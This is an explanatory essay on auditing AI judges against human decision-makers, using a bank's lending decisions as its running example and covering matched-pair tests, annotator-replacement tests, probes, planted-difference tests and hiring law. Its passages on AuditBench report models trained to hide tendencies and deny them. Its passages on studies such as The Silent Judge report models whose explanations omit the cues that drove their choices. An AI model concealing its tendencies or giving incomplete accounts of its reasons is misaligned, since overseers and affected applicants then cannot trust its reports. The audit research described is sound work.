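An audit that compared real employed applicants with real self-employed ones would need about 4,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, if about half of applicants succeed. The matched-pair test would need about 870 applications, each judged twice, for the same chance, because it removes the variation between applicants. The real groups may also differ in income or repayment history, so comparing them wouldn't show what caused the gap.

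The people in a group audit also have to represent those the AI will judge. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) divided a set of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who each estimated how differently an AI moderator treated comments about two groups. The middle 90% of the estimates spanned 0.14 when the auditors' samples were alike and 1.81 when the samples differed greatly. With the very different samples, many auditors also got the direction of the difference in treatment wrong.

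Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the matched-pair approach in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model read a few applications and suggested cues that might matter. For each cue, a model then wrote two versions of every application. The researchers used McNemar's test to find cues that changed decisions, and they required stronger evidence because they were testing many cues at once.

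One study tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. In lending, five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two models also favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, which an audit limited to race and sex would have missed.

The method can find only the cues that the first model suggests, and a quality filter removed 42% of those. Rewriting an application to change one cue can also change another. The study had no human judges, so it shows which cues affected the models' judgments but not whether people would have given those cues the same weight.

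### Passing as one more human rater

Some auditors test whether an AI could take one person's place on a panel of raters, instead of comparing it with a single correct answer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the AI matches the remaining raters about as well as that person did. The AI passes if it does so for at least half the raters.

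That procedure requires the same people to rate every case. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test draws three human ratings for each case, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this hundreds of times with different samples of cases and ratings. Agreement runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, and the AI passes if the test can rule out a loss larger than

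0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people agree at 0.60, for example, the largest acceptable loss is 0.04.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the AI passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. Results varied greatly by task. All the models passed on one set of texts, but on a dataset about loneliness, replacing one person with even the best AI reduced agreement from 0.90 to 0.61.

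Passing the test means little if the human raters barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Panel size also matters, because one rater's effect on agreement shrinks in proportion to the number of raters, as He and colleagues showed. When they replaced one of 43 people judging political statements with random answers, agreement fell only from 0.098 to 0.090.

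An AI can also pass while leaning consistently in one direction. Suppose the bank assembles 1,000 pairs of applicants, each with one person who is stronger on income and one who is stronger on repayment:

| | Two officers compared | AI and an officer compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which they agree | 800 | 800 |
| First judge alone prefers the stronger income | 100 | 170 |
| First judge alone prefers the stronger repayment | 100 | 30 |

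The AI agrees with the officer as often as another officer does, so it could pass an equivalence test. But its disagreements don't cancel out across many loans as the officers' do, so if the AI replaces all the officers, its preference for income will affect the bank's whole loan book. McNemar's test would easily detect this, with a statistic of 98 for the AI and 0 for the officers.

The make-up of the panel can also hide a difference. In another simulation, the raters belonged to a larger and a smaller group with different views. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, or using a stricter version of the test that also fails an AI if it makes the panel agree too much. The stricter version would help protect variety, but it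 wouldn't catch the lean towards income in the table.

### Reviewing disagreements and randomising live cases

Once the AI and the officers have independently judged the same live applications, the bank can learn a lot from their disagreements. Suppose they disagree on 800 out of 10,000. If the AI refused 700 and the officers refused 100, the AI is either stricter or more pessimistic about risk. If the split is 400 each way, neither side is stricter overall, but the AI may be approving people like the nurse and refusing people like the translator.

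Experts can then review the 800 applications without knowing which decision came from the AI. Each expert estimates the risk of default before choosing between the decisions, and notes any fact that the AI or the officer missed. The disagreements most likely to reflect different values are those where everyone had the facts right and expected the same risk. The bank should also mix in some applications on which the AI and the officers agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss mistakes that both made.

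The review can't establish whose tradeoffs the bank should adopt. Experts from the lending department will probably side with the officers, but that would only show that people in the department share a view.

Random assignment is a better way to find out what happens when the AI takes over. The car lender and the recruitment firm in the earlier sections both used it. Chance determines whether the AI or an officer judges each application, so both get similar applicants. If their approval rates for self-employed people differ, for instance, the difference must come from how they judge. Follow-up then shows how the loans turned out.

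The bank still doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to a small random sample of them and accepts the extra losses. Defaults can also take years to appear, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

### Cues that the reasons leave out

Reading an AI's explanations takes much less work than any experiment, but explanations often omit the cue that changed the decision. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two models choose the better of two answers and explain why. They attached made-up labels that dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned a label.

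A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), used six models and added labels for the author's age, sex, ethnicity and education. With the date labels, Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 percentage points, and it never mentioned the dates.

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were exceptions on factual questions, where they mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations. On stories, they did so in 0% and 5%, although both models' choices still shifted by about 30 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's explanations will be as informative on one task as on another.

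Some of the shift on factual questions may be sensible, since a recent explanation is more likely to be up to date. The models also gave only brief reasons, so they had little room to list every influence. Neither point explains why a date should matter so much for a story and never appear in the models' reasons.

A model's mention of a cue is also weak evidence that the cue affected its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than other models did, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant to the loan.

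The bank still has to audit the reasons given for refusals, because applicants rely on them and because the mortgage study showed that they can differ between groups even when refusal rates barely do. But the bank has to change the cues to learn what influenced the decision.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with a model's files can examine the internal activity that leads to a decision. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 64 openly available models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity which of two answers people preferred.

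The gains were largest on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 models matched the human choice 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the probe matched it 84.6% of the time. Much of that gain came from superficial features. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and similar features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

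Averaged over eight other benchmarks, the probe matched people 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the models' verdicts when each model judged the answers in both orders. But on one set of human preferences, hh-rlhf, the probe did slightly worse than the verdicts (55.5% against 58.2%). It also had no advantage on two tasks where the models scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Organisations would most like to use a probe on AI judges of essays and loan applications, but many of those judges score answers this way, so a probe may add least there.

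Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information a researcher can extract from a model and information the model used in its decision. Their probes show only that the information can be extracted. In an audit of values, a successful probe helps rule out the possibility that the model lacked the relevant information. It doesn't show whether the model failed to use that information or weighted it differently than people do.

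The method also needs human labels to train the probe, so its results reflect the labellers' tastes. Most organisations that rent a commercial model can't see its internal activity.

### Testing the auditors with planted differences

An audit may find no difference because none exists or because the audit is too weak to detect it. Researchers can tell which by planting a known difference in a model and checking whether auditors find it.

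Arcuschin and colleagues tested their own method this way, instructing a model to favour or penalise particular cues, in some cases without disclosing it. The method classified 92.5% of 80 test cases correctly. Its mistakes were all missed biases, so it is better at confirming a difference than at ruling one out.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which an AI investigator must identify a model's hidden tendency without a list of candidates. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 tendencies, such as excessive deference to users, and to avoid admitting it. The investigator did best with tools that tried many varied prompts, and worse with tools that inspected the models' internals. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the tendency into the model, so an audit method that works on one planted difference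 may fail on a similar one with a different origin.

The planted difference also has to be present in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. An auditor who reported no difference in one of the other 6 might have been right.

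The bank can use a simpler version of the test, because its AI usually has nothing to conceal. The bank can tell a copy of its AI to give steady income twice as much weight, confirm that the copy's decisions change, and give the copy to its auditors without telling them what is different. If they can't find the change, their clean report on the real AI is only weak evidence that it has no similar problem.

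### What hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains what an audit must contain. If the tool selects people, the auditor must report the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that it selected. If the tool gives scores, the auditor must report the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor must also report each group's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

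An audit that compares impact ratios can miss a complete reversal of priorities. Suppose 100 experienced people and 100 people with high test scores apply for 100 jobs, and half of each group are women. Recruiters would pick everyone with experience, and the AI picks everyone with a high score. Both select 50% of the men and 50% of the women, so every impact ratio is 1, even though the AI reverses the recruiters' decision on all 200 applicants.

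Using the median also hides how severe the AI is. If a new version scores everyone 20 points lower, the same people remain above the median, but an employer with a fixed pass mark will reject more applicants. The law also doesn't require auditors to check age, disability or the reasons a tool gives. A yearly audit can miss several model changes.

Compliance is another problem. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Once the researchers allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data, many of the tools could have fallen below the four-fifths mark. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the audits as studies of disparate impact because they measure only that kind of bias.

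The state's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

The European Union's AI Act covers more uses and relies less on a single statistic. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit-scoring systems among the high-risk uses. The main duties for these systems don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 but left the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers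 the high-risk rules too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the reform mostly delayed them.

An employer can't always leave these duties to its supplier. A company takes on the provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's AI for a high-risk use, for example by turning a general chatbot into a CV screener (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

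The Act's duties could lead an employer to look for differences in tradeoffs, but they don't require it to compare how the AI and its recruiters weigh qualifications. An employer could document its data, measure accuracy and put a person in charge without discovering that the AI gives more weight to test scores than to experience. That person may not notice either, especially if they see the AI's score before forming a view.

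### A sequence for replacing human judges

An organisation replacing human judges could combine the designs in this order. The bank serves as the example, but an employer, platform or journal could do the same.

1. Before the AI arrives, have officers judge a few hundred past applications on their own, and some of them twice. Ask for a risk estimate as well as a decision. These cases become the anchor set, so include applicants like the nurse and the translator, and keep them private.
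2. Choose the human standard, and write down how much difference in weights and thresholds the bank will accept. Managers who wait for the results may be tempted to approve whatever the AI does.
3. Run the quality check, counting refused good applicants and approved bad loans separately. Reject an AI that fails, since its tradeoffs will be hard to interpret.
4. Give the officers and the AI the same factorial experiment. Tell both what a default costs, and collect the AI's risk estimates in separate conversations from its decisions.
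5. Run matched-pair tests on race, sex and other features that should carry no weight, then check selection rates and reasons by group. Plant a known difference in a copy of the AI to make sure the tests can find one.
6. Let the AI judge live applications without affecting them. Have experts review its disagreements with the officers blind, and correct any missing facts before concluding that values differ.
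7. If the remaining differences are acceptable, randomly assign a small share of applications to the AI and follow the results. Expand its share gradually.
8. After the handover, rerun the anchor set on a schedule and whenever the model or prompt changes. Keep sending a small random sample of applications to officers who can't see the AI's score.

A small lender that can't afford all of this could still spend an afternoon asking its officers and the AI to choose between 20 pairs of applicants, each with one applicant strong on income and the other strong on repayment. If the officers mostly choose one kind of applicant and the AI mostly chooses the other, the lender will have learned that they weigh income and repayment differently, which years of accuracy figures might never show.
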